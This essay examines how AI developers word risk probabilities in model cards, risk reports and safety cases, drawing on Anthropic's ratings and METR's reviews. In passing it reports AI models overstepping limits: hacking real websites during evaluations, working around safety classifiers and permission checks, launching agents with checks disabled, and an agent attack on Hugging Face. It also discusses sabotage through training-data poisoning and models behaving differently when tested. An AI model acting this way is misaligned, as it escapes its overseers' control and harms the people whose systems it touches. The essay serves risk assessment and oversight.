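# How AI developers should communicate uncertainty in risk probabilities in model documentation and safety cases

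## Model cards, risk reports and safety cases, and what a risk probability says

AI developers publish documents about the dangers of their models, which range from a face detector that misses some people's faces to a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon. For the most serious dangers, the developer usually judges how probable the harm is, for example by calling a catastrophe "unlikely" or the risk "very low". Communicating uncertainty means telling readers how probable the developer thinks the harm is and how well supported that judgement is. Engineers and regulators in other fields have worked on this for decades, but AI developers started recently, using documents that were mostly first created for other purposes.

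### The documents and their readers

The model card began as a short record of performance. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach one or two pages on what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people. The template includes results for each group because commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only once the systems were in use. Under "Metrics", it also has a field for "approaches to uncertainty and variability", where the card's author explains how they arrived at each figure and how much it might vary, using measures such as a standard deviation, a confidence interval or an average over five runs. The sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs gives 95% confidence intervals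 for its error rates.

That field covers error bars for test scores. The original template handles harm separately, in prose, under "Ethical considerations", where Mitchell and colleagues ask card authors to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large. Those who cannot do so should write that they considered the harms and that these remain unknown. The template gives no guidance on method, and neither of the two sample cards states a likelihood of harm.

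A model card helps readers decide whether a model suits a particular purpose. Those readers include engineers choosing a component, firms considering a purchase and officials drafting rules. The format has spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered some 32,000 cards and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

A system card applies the idea of a model card to a whole product, covering the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. The developer issues it when it launches a large model. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials read it to judge whether the launch was reasonable, but the developer has usually decided to launch before they see it.

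Catastrophic risk depends on everything a company is running, including models it uses only internally, so periodic risk reports suit it better than assessments at each launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some it has not, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The staff experts who draft the report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment.

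The policy also distinguishes absolute risk, the total from all sources, from marginal risk, which is what one developer's system adds to the risk that exists anyway. If rival models would help a poisoner just as much, a new model's marginal risk may be small while the absolute risk is large. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own addition is limited. If a marginal risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

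These reports are new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for future obligations and released it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic issued the first full Risk Report under its current policy in February 2026.

The safety case is much older and comes from engineering. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Typically the people responsible for the system write the case, and a regulator or a senior board reads it to decide whether the system may operate. The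 argument's overall conclusion is called the top-level claim. The author supports it with smaller claims, supports those with evidence, and explains at every step why the lower level supports the one above.

The wording of a safety case's top-level claim matters. Feakins and colleagues quote two early proposals for AI safety cases, one referring to a system that is "unlikely to cause significant harm" and the other to a system "safe enough to deploy in a given way". "Unlikely" expresses a probability, but "safe enough" also includes a decision about how much risk to tolerate, which a reader may well reject even if they accept the probability.

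Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases tend to be written at the end of development. The developer tests a finished model, finds no problems and argues from that result. Aero-engine makers base their argument on design choices throughout development as well as on tests, and they keep the safety case in use until the engine leaves service. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published AI example in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on the evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The wording is also a problem because "no risk" means a probability of zero, which no amount of testing can establish.

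These kinds of document overlap in practice. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* addresses misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) through eight numbered claims with sub-claims, much as a safety case would. A reader who learns to analyze a probability in one kind of document can do so in the others.

### What the number means

Suppose a factory has used the same type of safety valve for ten years. The valve stuck 40 times in 40,000 operations, so the engineers put the chance of its sticking at 1 in 1,000 per operation. Another factory has just installed a valve of a new design, which has no records. Its engineers think there is a 99% chance that the design is sound and the valve never sticks, and a 1% chance that a flaw in the seal makes it stick one time in ten. Their best guess is therefore also 1 in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1).

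For a single operation tomorrow, with no chance to check anything first, both factories face the same chance of a stuck valve, but their risks differ over the next thousand operations. The old valve will stick about once, and very probably fewer than five times. The new valve will most likely never stick, but there is a 1% chance that it sticks about a hundred times.

The value of further testing differs even more. Another fifty smooth operations would not change the old valve's figure. Fifty smooth trials of the new valve would cut its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190,000, while a single failure would raise it to 1 in 10. So the owners of the old valve should fit a backup and budget for repairs, and the owners of the new one should bench-test it before relying on it. Someone who sees only "1 in 1,000" cannot tell which to do.

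The old valve's figure is a long-run frequency, the share of a great many operations in which the valve sticks. The new valve's figure is a degree of belief, or how strongly its engineers expect a failure given what they know. Both kinds of probability follow the same arithmetic, but an outsider can check a frequency by counting. To judge a degree of belief, the outsider needs the reasons behind it or a record of how well the same people have judged before. A probability of AI catastrophe has to be a degree of belief because there is no long series of comparable cases to count. The estimate can still draw on frequencies, such as how often attempts to get past a safety filter succeed.

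From here on, *likelihood* means the probability that a defined harm occurs in a defined period or amount of use. (Statisticians also use the word for the probability of the data under a given hypothesis.) *Confidence* means how well the evidence and argument support the stated likelihood. The two valves have the same likelihood of sticking, but the old valve's figure deserves far more confidence. Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. An author who has low confidence in a "very low" rating thinks that new evidence could change the rating a lot, but doesn't necessarily think that the risk is high.

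Confidence can be low for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Statistical uncertainty comes from limited observations. Forty failures in ten years could, by chance, have been thirty or fifty. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the assumptions linking the evidence to the harm are right. If the records come from valves in fresh water and the factory now pumps seawater, for example, the old failure rate may not apply. Completeness uncertainty concerns ways harm could occur that the analysis left out, such as a mechanic bolting the valve open during maintenance and forgetting about it.

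More observations of the same kind reduce only the statistical uncertainty. This is a serious limit for AI, where it is often easy to run a test another thousand times but the doubt comes from other sources. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", meaning that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it more often than Anthropic thinks. That is model uncertainty, and a thousand more runs of a test that the model recognises would not reduce it. The report also makes a separate claim, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", about completeness, which is whether Anthropic has thought of the ways things could go wrong. Making this a separate claim is good practice, since otherwise the assumption goes unstated and nobody argues for it.

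Authors often express statistical uncertainty as one of two kinds of range, which have confusingly similar names. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For the old valve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 failures per 1,000 operations. If many factories with such valves each kept ten years of records and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Strictly, this does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.7 and 1.4.

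A *credible interval* does support that statement. It is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a model and a prior, which is what the analyst believed before seeing the data. With forty failures on record, the two intervals nearly coincide under most reasonable priors. With no failures and few trials, the credible interval depends mostly on the prior, and two analysts can reasonably reach quite different ranges from the same evidence. An author who gives a credible interval for something that has never happened should therefore also state the prior. Neither interval accounts for seawater or the forgetful mechanic unless the analyst builds them into the model.

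A single figure may also be either a *point estimate*, the author's best estimate of the risk, or an *upper bound*, a value the author claims the risk does not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. The old valve's point estimate is 1 in 1,000, and its upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.3 in 1,000. Point estimates are more useful for comparing two valves, and the upper bound is more useful for enforcing a safety limit.

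The level attached to a bound is part of its meaning. The new valve's engineers are 99% sure that it never sticks, so at a 95% level their upper bound on its failure rate is zero. At a 99.5% level, the bound is 1 in 10. Both bounds follow from the same beliefs, and an author who reported an upper bound of zero without the level would mislead readers.

### Why AI developers find this hard

Developers of advanced AI are nearly always in the position of the second factory, because the harms that matter most in their risk reports are rare or have never happened. The policy's section on novel chemical and biological weapons, for instance, covers events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's general term "catastrophic risk" refers to harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Developers have no ten-year record of such events, and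 the absence of past incidents is weak evidence of safety when the dangerous capability may be only months old.

Unlike the old valve, an AI system also changes before a record can build up. In the first model cards, Mitchell and colleagues showed two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The earlier version handled words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and they argued for a new card with every release. The pace is now faster. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a single new model, Claude Mythos Preview, about six weeks after its first Risk Report, and by August it had Mythos 5 to assess. Developers in this position rely on experience with earlier models, which is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic does so in one sub-claim of its August report, but concedes in the same report that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with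 scale".

Developers also have an interest in how their own risks are rated. Anthropic's staff draft its Risk Reports and its chief executive approves them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company's share offering of 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. (They write for the Center for AI Safety, which had led a public statement against the company's risk-taking the day before.) A rating of "high" would be expensive. OpenAI's employees also write its launch documents. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led that work until he resigned, saying that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. These facts give readers a reason to want the grounds for a rating as well as the rating, though they don't prove that anyone has shaded one.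 Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own format, writing that its usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever fills it in.

Outside review is the usual remedy, but its value depends on what reviewers are allowed to see and say. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was done on better terms. The reviewers had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing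 material. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

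## How developers word risk now, and what reviewers found

Anthropic has rated catastrophic risks in words since its pilot report of October 2025, and has now published enough ratings to compare over time. The pilot covered only sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". In the blog post announcing the pilot, Bowman and colleagues wrote "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shortened this to "very low but not negligible", and Anthropic used the shorter form from February 2026.

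"Not completely negligible" and "not negligible" probably stand for the same judgement, but the first describes a risk that most people could ignore and the second describes one they shouldn't. METR also quoted Anthropic's explanation of the "very low" label, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a catastrophe. This explanation gives the reader a second phrase to interpret.

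### Anthropic's labels over a year

In February 2026 Anthropic extended its ratings to the four threats in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows these ratings next to the wording in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released on 1 September. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards.

| Threat | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
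|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low rather than very low |
| Automated research and development (R&D) that rapidly speeds up a dangerous field | Very low | Low |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, but still not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | No label in the summary; model judged to be below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |

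Anthropic gives no numerical range for any of these labels in the February report's introduction, summary of findings or opening account of sabotage, and the table of contents lists no section that defines them. Readers can rank the labels, but they can't tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk. Yet Anthropic's public log of changes to its scaling policy says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

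Even the order is hard to rely on, because Anthropic also uses "low" loosely to cover "very low". In February, it rated the risk "very low" for three of its four priority threat models, then immediately summarised the risks as "low for each of our priority threat models". It also described the risk from automated R&D as "very low" in the summary but "low for the time being" in the argument meant to support it. So when Anthropic wrote in September that it continued to assess this risk as low, readers couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the rating had gone up since February. Anthropic also dropped "very" from its wording for known weapons, and again readers can't tell from the card's summary whether it had raised the rating or was just writing more loosely.

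Anthropic did give two example cases to help readers interpret the sabotage rating. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider it "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, with the exact likelihood depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. These examples are useful because an outsider can check which conditions hold, but Claude Opus 4.6, the model the report mainly covers, falls between them. Anthropic describes it as highly capable but not fully reliable at tasks that would take a specialist hours, and uses it both with and without human operators.

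In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic also writes that the sabotage that concerns it most would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly 50% or more in relative terms (from 2% to at least 3%, for example). This figure measures the harm a successful act of sabotage would do. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the chance that such sabotage happens, which is what most readers will take "very low" to describe.

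In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label "very low" hadn't changed, so only the comparison indicated that the risk had risen. Comparisons like this are easier to defend than absolute levels, because the same staff can examine both models and list the differences. But readers still can't tell from the phrase how much higher the risk was, or how much more it could rise before "very low" no longer applied.

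### When uncertainty changes the label

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) went through the report's numbered claims in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic concluded from these claims that the risk from the pathways it had analysed was very low, but then assessed the risk "to be only low due to increased uncertainty". In the September card, Anthropic gave the same reason and attributed the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

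Several of the August claims assume that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three of those cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Missing these incidents gives Anthropic good reason to trust its monitoring less, even if none of them came close to a catastrophe.

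The new label could mean two things. Anthropic's best estimate of the risk may have stayed the same, but the company trusted it less and chose a higher label to be safe, which would make "low" something like an upper bound. Or the best estimate may have risen because the incidents made it more likely that the argument was flawed.

Some invented numbers show how the second could happen. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they aren't. Someone who is 99% sure the arguments are sound should put the overall risk at about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents lower that confidence to 90%, the overall risk rises more than fivefold, to about 1 in 900, even though the arguments still imply a risk of 1 in 10,000.

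If February's "very low" was a best estimate and August's "low" was an upper bound, the change in wording doesn't show that the likelihood rose. Journalists understandably took it as a rise. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the risks as still low but "not as low" as in the previous report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm. They may have been right, but readers can't tell from one word whether the likelihood rose, the confidence fell, or both.

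Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", was clearer because it stated the likelihood and the confidence separately. In August, Anthropic instead included an adjustment for uncertainty in the "low" rating itself. A comparable August statement might have read: "Our arguments support a rating of 'very low'. We trust them less since the recent incidents, and the true level could be 'low' or higher." This is longer, but a reader who disagrees can see which part to dispute. Anthropic did separate the two in at least one August claim, which calls the expected harm from one kind of hidden misalignment low but "with less confidence" than the claim before it.

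Mowshowitz agreed with the move to "low". He thought doubt about Anthropic's model of the risk was enough to justify it, even for someone who accepted every claim. He also noticed that the report's own ratings made "low" the minimum, because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the report had used numbers, anyone could have checked this by adding them up.

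Verbal probabilities are even harder to interpret when they have to be multiplied. Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It calls severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected "very unlikely" (Claim 3), and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm (Claim 6). A reader could reasonably take these to mean 1% and 70%, which gives 0.3% of the worst-case harm (0.01 × 0.3). Another could reasonably take them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25% (0.05 × 0.45), more than seven times as much. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because he thinks misalignment that had escaped detection would probably have escaped the safeguards too.

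### "Cannot rule out" and other threshold findings

Developers also publish findings about capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, whose levels include "High" and "Critical", has written that it "cannot rule out" that a model reaches a level, and has treated a model as High as a precaution. Google DeepMind states in its Frontier Safety Framework reports whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", and it sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says in the September card that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model has crossed this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent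 models as if they had.

"Cannot rule out" means that the developer's tests and arguments haven't excluded a possibility. A developer could truthfully use the phrase whether it thinks the chance that its model has crossed the relevant threshold is 5% or 70%.

A developer that writes "treated as High", by contrast, is reporting a decision, which it can make without first settling on a probability. Customers and officials learn which safeguards to expect, which is often what they most need to know. This is a sensible way to act under doubt, but people may later quote the decision as a finding, either that the model was dangerous or that the company had no real evidence that it was. The developer can prevent much of this by adding a sentence on how likely it thinks it is that the model crossed the threshold.

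A threshold finding describes what a model can do, while a risk rating also depends on who has access to the model and what prevents them from misusing it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities but still rates the risk from known weapons as low, because it relies on safeguards to block most misuse.

Developers also vary in how much they explain when they find that a model falls short of a threshold. From a plain "not reached", readers can't tell how close the model came or how sure the developer is. Anthropic gave more detail about CB-2, its higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The company determined that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross it and listed the weaknesses behind that finding, such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who tested the model scored it at the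 level of a world-leading specialist.

The card also includes evidence that points the other way. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' view that generalists with the model had largely overcome the expertise gap for this task. Readers can use this evidence to judge whether "some uncertainty" is the right description.

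Anthropic described its test of whether the model could run influence campaigns as "inconclusive". A version of the model trained without the usual refusals had scored in the range linked to a threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test seemed to have hit its ceiling, and it measured success against simulated people instead of real ones. "Inconclusive" was a better choice than "not reached", which would have presented a weak test as reassuring evidence.

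### The survey behind a "very low" rating

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines in detail the evidence for one of the February labels. Anthropic had described the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field as "very low".

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model wasn't close to fully automating AI research. Because Anthropic knows AI research best, it used that field as an early indicator for the others, and concluded that the risk was very low in every field. Most of its automated tests could no longer support the claim about entry-level work, because models had already reached the maximum scores. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

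The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR observed that the answers were compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%.

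A chance just under 50% is much higher than "very low". To conclude from it that the risk of catastrophe was below 1%, for example, Anthropic would have needed to show that catastrophe was less than 2% likely even if the model could replace its researchers (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). It didn't argue this, because its case rested on the model lacking that capability. A bigger survey with the same answer options wouldn't have narrowed the range. METR classed the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one.

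Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message. It wrote in its system card for Opus 4.6 that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model "upon reflection". In the Risk Report it then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be so, but a missing answer shouldn't be counted as a "no". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one person hadn't directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

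The follow-up could have biased the result. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied higher risk, and staff may find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed these five people hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. METR also worried about the survey's framing. The title and opening line told staff that their answers would help to rule a higher capability level in or out, and the table containing the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR treated these as minor issues too, but all the issues would bias the result towards a lower rating.

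METR also had significant objections unrelated to how Anthropic ran the survey. It doubted that staff could judge such questions well, because its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers about that. It wanted an explicit argument that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other fields. It also pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the dangers Anthropic described could still follow.

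One correction concerned the wording of a survey question, which had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. The Risk Report left out "modest", so staff who thought that small improvements wouldn't be enough appeared to have said the same about improvements of any size. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word and correct the count of answers, so it published its original review of the report as received and an updated review that assumed both changes. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) recommended the original review.

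METR still agreed with the rating. It thought the risk was very low, but that Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied partly on its own tests of the model and partly on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic also supplied further information in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

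METR had months of uneventful public use to consider in May, but Anthropic did not when it released Opus 4.6. That is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings to judge a launch. The rating may still have been right in February, but the evidence Anthropic published for it then was too weak to show this, so a reader who relied on the label would have been relying on the company's judgement.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about a separate report on sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It again gave some weight to the model's record in public use, which was then only weeks long. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions.

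This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR doesn't define "very low" either. METR could mean 1 in 100 while Anthropic means 1 in 10,000. The broader a label is, the more easily a reviewer can accept it while disputing the reasons for it. The reviews' discussion of evidence is therefore more informative than their verdict on the label.

### The case for words

Developers have good reasons to be wary of putting numbers on catastrophic risks. Anthropic does count what it can observe. In the September card, it reports "rare" cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases of it launching other agents with the checks switched off, and adds that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Nobody can produce a count like this for catastrophes. Anthropic calls its novel-weapons threat "inherently uncertain",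 and a figure such as 0.3% for it would look like a measurement when it was a guess. Journalists would also quote the figure without its qualifications.

A formal calculation may not be much use anyway. Mowshowitz accepts that one can in principle add up the expected harm from every misaligned computation, as Anthropic's August report does on paper, but says he doesn't know how to do this or how he would use the answer. He found the report's disclosures of things that had gone wrong more useful. He also says he takes such documents seriously but not literally, since he expects developers to change a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act cautiously with a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. But if he is right about how companies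 behave, the exact label matters less than what the company does next.

These arguments are strong against a single precise figure but much weaker against a range or a rough ceiling. Anthropic's staff had to decide in August that one label no longer fitted and another did, so they had some idea, however vague, of where "very low" ends. Their judgement is a guess whether or not they state that boundary, but leaving it unstated makes readers guess what the label means. Developers could keep the words and spare readers that guess by using a published probability scale, which ties each phrase to a range.

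Anthropic was also already asking its staff for probabilities, using a 50% threshold that is as hard to judge as any other. METR recommended adding an option closer to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter their own percentage. Either change would have shown how many of the 16 thought the chance was tiny and how many thought only that it was below 50%.

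## Defining the harm, the exposure and the period

A published scale can tie "very low" to a range such as "below 1%", but readers also need to know what the 1% refers to. A 1% risk per task is very different from a 1% risk per year. Before estimating a probability, the author has to define the event, the amount of use and the period, and make a few less obvious choices.

The example from here on is an invented company that sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its customers' computers. The harm is that the agent, without authorisation, destroys customer data worth over $1 million. This happens on average once per million tasks, and customers give the agent 2 million tasks a year.

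### What counts as the event

In that definition, "destroys" excludes data that the agent leaks, and the $1 million threshold excludes a thousand deletions of $5,000 each, although together they cost $5 million. The author also has to say how to value data and whether it counts as destroyed if the customer restores it from a backup. This example counts only permanent losses and values data at the cost of recreating it.

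"Without authorisation" excludes deletions that the customer asked for, but includes an agent that misreads a folder name and deletes the wrong folder. This definition applies whatever the agent intended. Anthropic's reports do take intentions into account, though the company has changed how it treats them. In February 2026, its sabotage threat included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to Mowshowitz, the August report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, and covers only computations that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for its models.

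It makes sense to separate mistakes from bad aims, since better training in file handling won't fix a model with bad aims. But Mowshowitz thinks a definition that excludes mistakes misses too much. He saw mostly incidental harm, including damage to the model training process, in the failures at OpenAI that led up to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An author who excludes mistakes from one rating should therefore cover them in another.

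The event being estimated can be the final harm or an earlier step towards it. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Such actions could be much more probable than a catastrophe, because many of them might not lead to one. They are also harder to recognise than a lost database, as people could disagree for years about whether an action contributed significantly. Even the meaning of "catastrophic" varies across Anthropic's documents. The word has its plain meaning in the company's risk reports, but in a June policy proposal Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California law.

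### Converting between tasks, customers and years

At one event per million tasks and 2 million tasks a year, the expected number of events is 2 a year. The chance that a single task finishes without an event is 0.999999. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 2 million do is 0.999999^2,000,000, which is very close to e^(−2), or about 14%. The chance of at least one event in a year is therefore about 86%.

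The same method works for other amounts of use. If an event has a small chance *p* of happening in each task, the chance of at least one event in *n* tasks is about 1 − e^(−*np*). The table applies this to the coding agent, assuming 4,000 customers who each give it 500 tasks a year, and 50 calls to the underlying model per task.

| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| One call to the model | 1 in 50 million |
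| One task | 1 in 1 million |
| One customer, one year | 1 in 2,000 |
| All customers, one day | About 1 in 180 |
| All customers, one year | About 86% |
| All customers, five years | Over 99.99% |

The company could truthfully report the same risk as "one in a million" per task or "86% a year". A customer deciding whether to buy the agent needs the 1 in 2,000, while the company's insurer needs the 86%. Giving both the rate per task and the number of tasks lets each reader work out the figure they need. The number of tasks also needs a date, because if use grows to 10 million tasks a year, the expected number of events rises to 10 even if the agent doesn't change.

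The 86% depends on the tasks being independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. For AI this is a strong assumption, since every customer may be running the same model. Suppose instead that losses come from faulty updates, each of which destroys ten customers' data before the company withdraws it. If a faulty update comes out once every five years on average, the expected number of losses is still 2 a year, but the chance of any loss in a year falls to 1 − e^(−0.2), about 18%. Most years would have no losses, and a year with any would usually have ten. The company would need a way to withdraw updates quickly, which matters much less if losses are independent.

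Anthropic attached neither a period nor an amount of use to the four ratings in the summary of findings in its February report. A rate per task would not suit some of these threats well. A model that secretly tampers with safety research might need to succeed only once, and the chance of that depends more on its access than on how many questions customers ask it. A period would still make sense, such as the three to six months until the next report.

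For sabotage, the author needs to state two periods, one for the model's action and one for the catastrophe it could cause. For example, one pathway Anthropic considers is a model poisoning the training data of later models, which might lead to a catastrophe years afterwards. "The risk this year" could then refer to either the poisoning or the catastrophe. A more definite wording is "the chance that a current model poisons the training data of later models before the next report, and that this leads to a catastrophe at any time".

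### Chance, number and expected harm

The two figures given so far for the coding agent, an 86% chance of at least one event in a year and an expected 2 events a year, don't include the size of the losses. Suppose that 99 of every 100 events cost $1.5 million and the other costs $150 million. The average loss per event is about $3 million, so the expected harm is about $6 million a year. Half of that comes from the $150 million losses, although the chance of one in any given year is only about 2%.

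The company then releases a new version that fails half as often but works on larger databases, so the average loss per failure is four times as high. The chance of at least one event in a year falls from 86% to 63%, while the expected harm doubles to $12 million. Depending on which measure they use, the company could correctly say that the risk has fallen and a critic could correctly say that it has doubled.

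Anthropic's reports could cause this confusion. In February the company discussed the likelihood and the magnitude of sabotage separately, then gave one rating for "risk". In August, according to Mowshowitz, it defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In the headings of the August report, the "low" in Claim 2 describes an expected harm, while the "very unlikely" in Claim 3 is a probability. A very unlikely condition can still carry a large expected harm if it would lead to a global catastrophe. Anthropic's method accounts for this, but someone skimming the headings could easily read "low" and "very unlikely" as two points on one scale.

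The choice of quantity also affects how readers interpret Anthropic's February example of sabotage that raises the likelihood of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Anthropic calls the "potential impact" of such sabotage nearly as big as that of its other main threats because it compares expected harms. The extra percentage point increases the expected harm from the catastrophe by half. But many readers would take "impact" to mean the harm done by a catastrophe that actually happens, and the added expected harm is only a hundredth of that.

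### Which versions and safeguards

Developers must also state which versions of an AI system a probability covers. In February, Anthropic's policy required a risk report to cover every model publicly available when the report was published. In July, Anthropic replaced this with a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff wouldn't have to work in last-minute changes. The August report describes the company as of 15 July. Mowshowitz says a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In its November review, METR specified the versions it meant, agreeing that the risks from "July 15th models" were low. By then Anthropic had released newer models, including Mythos 5.1.

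Developers also have to state which safeguards a rating assumes and check that they are running everywhere it assumes they are. Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons relied partly on classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. The Next Web reports that 133 million exchanges with contractors went through without the bioweapon filters over eleven months. The Russian technology site iXBT says in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the February report hadn't considered the platforms where this happened as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly malicious use. The February rating may still have been right, but it assumed better protection than Anthropic had in place.

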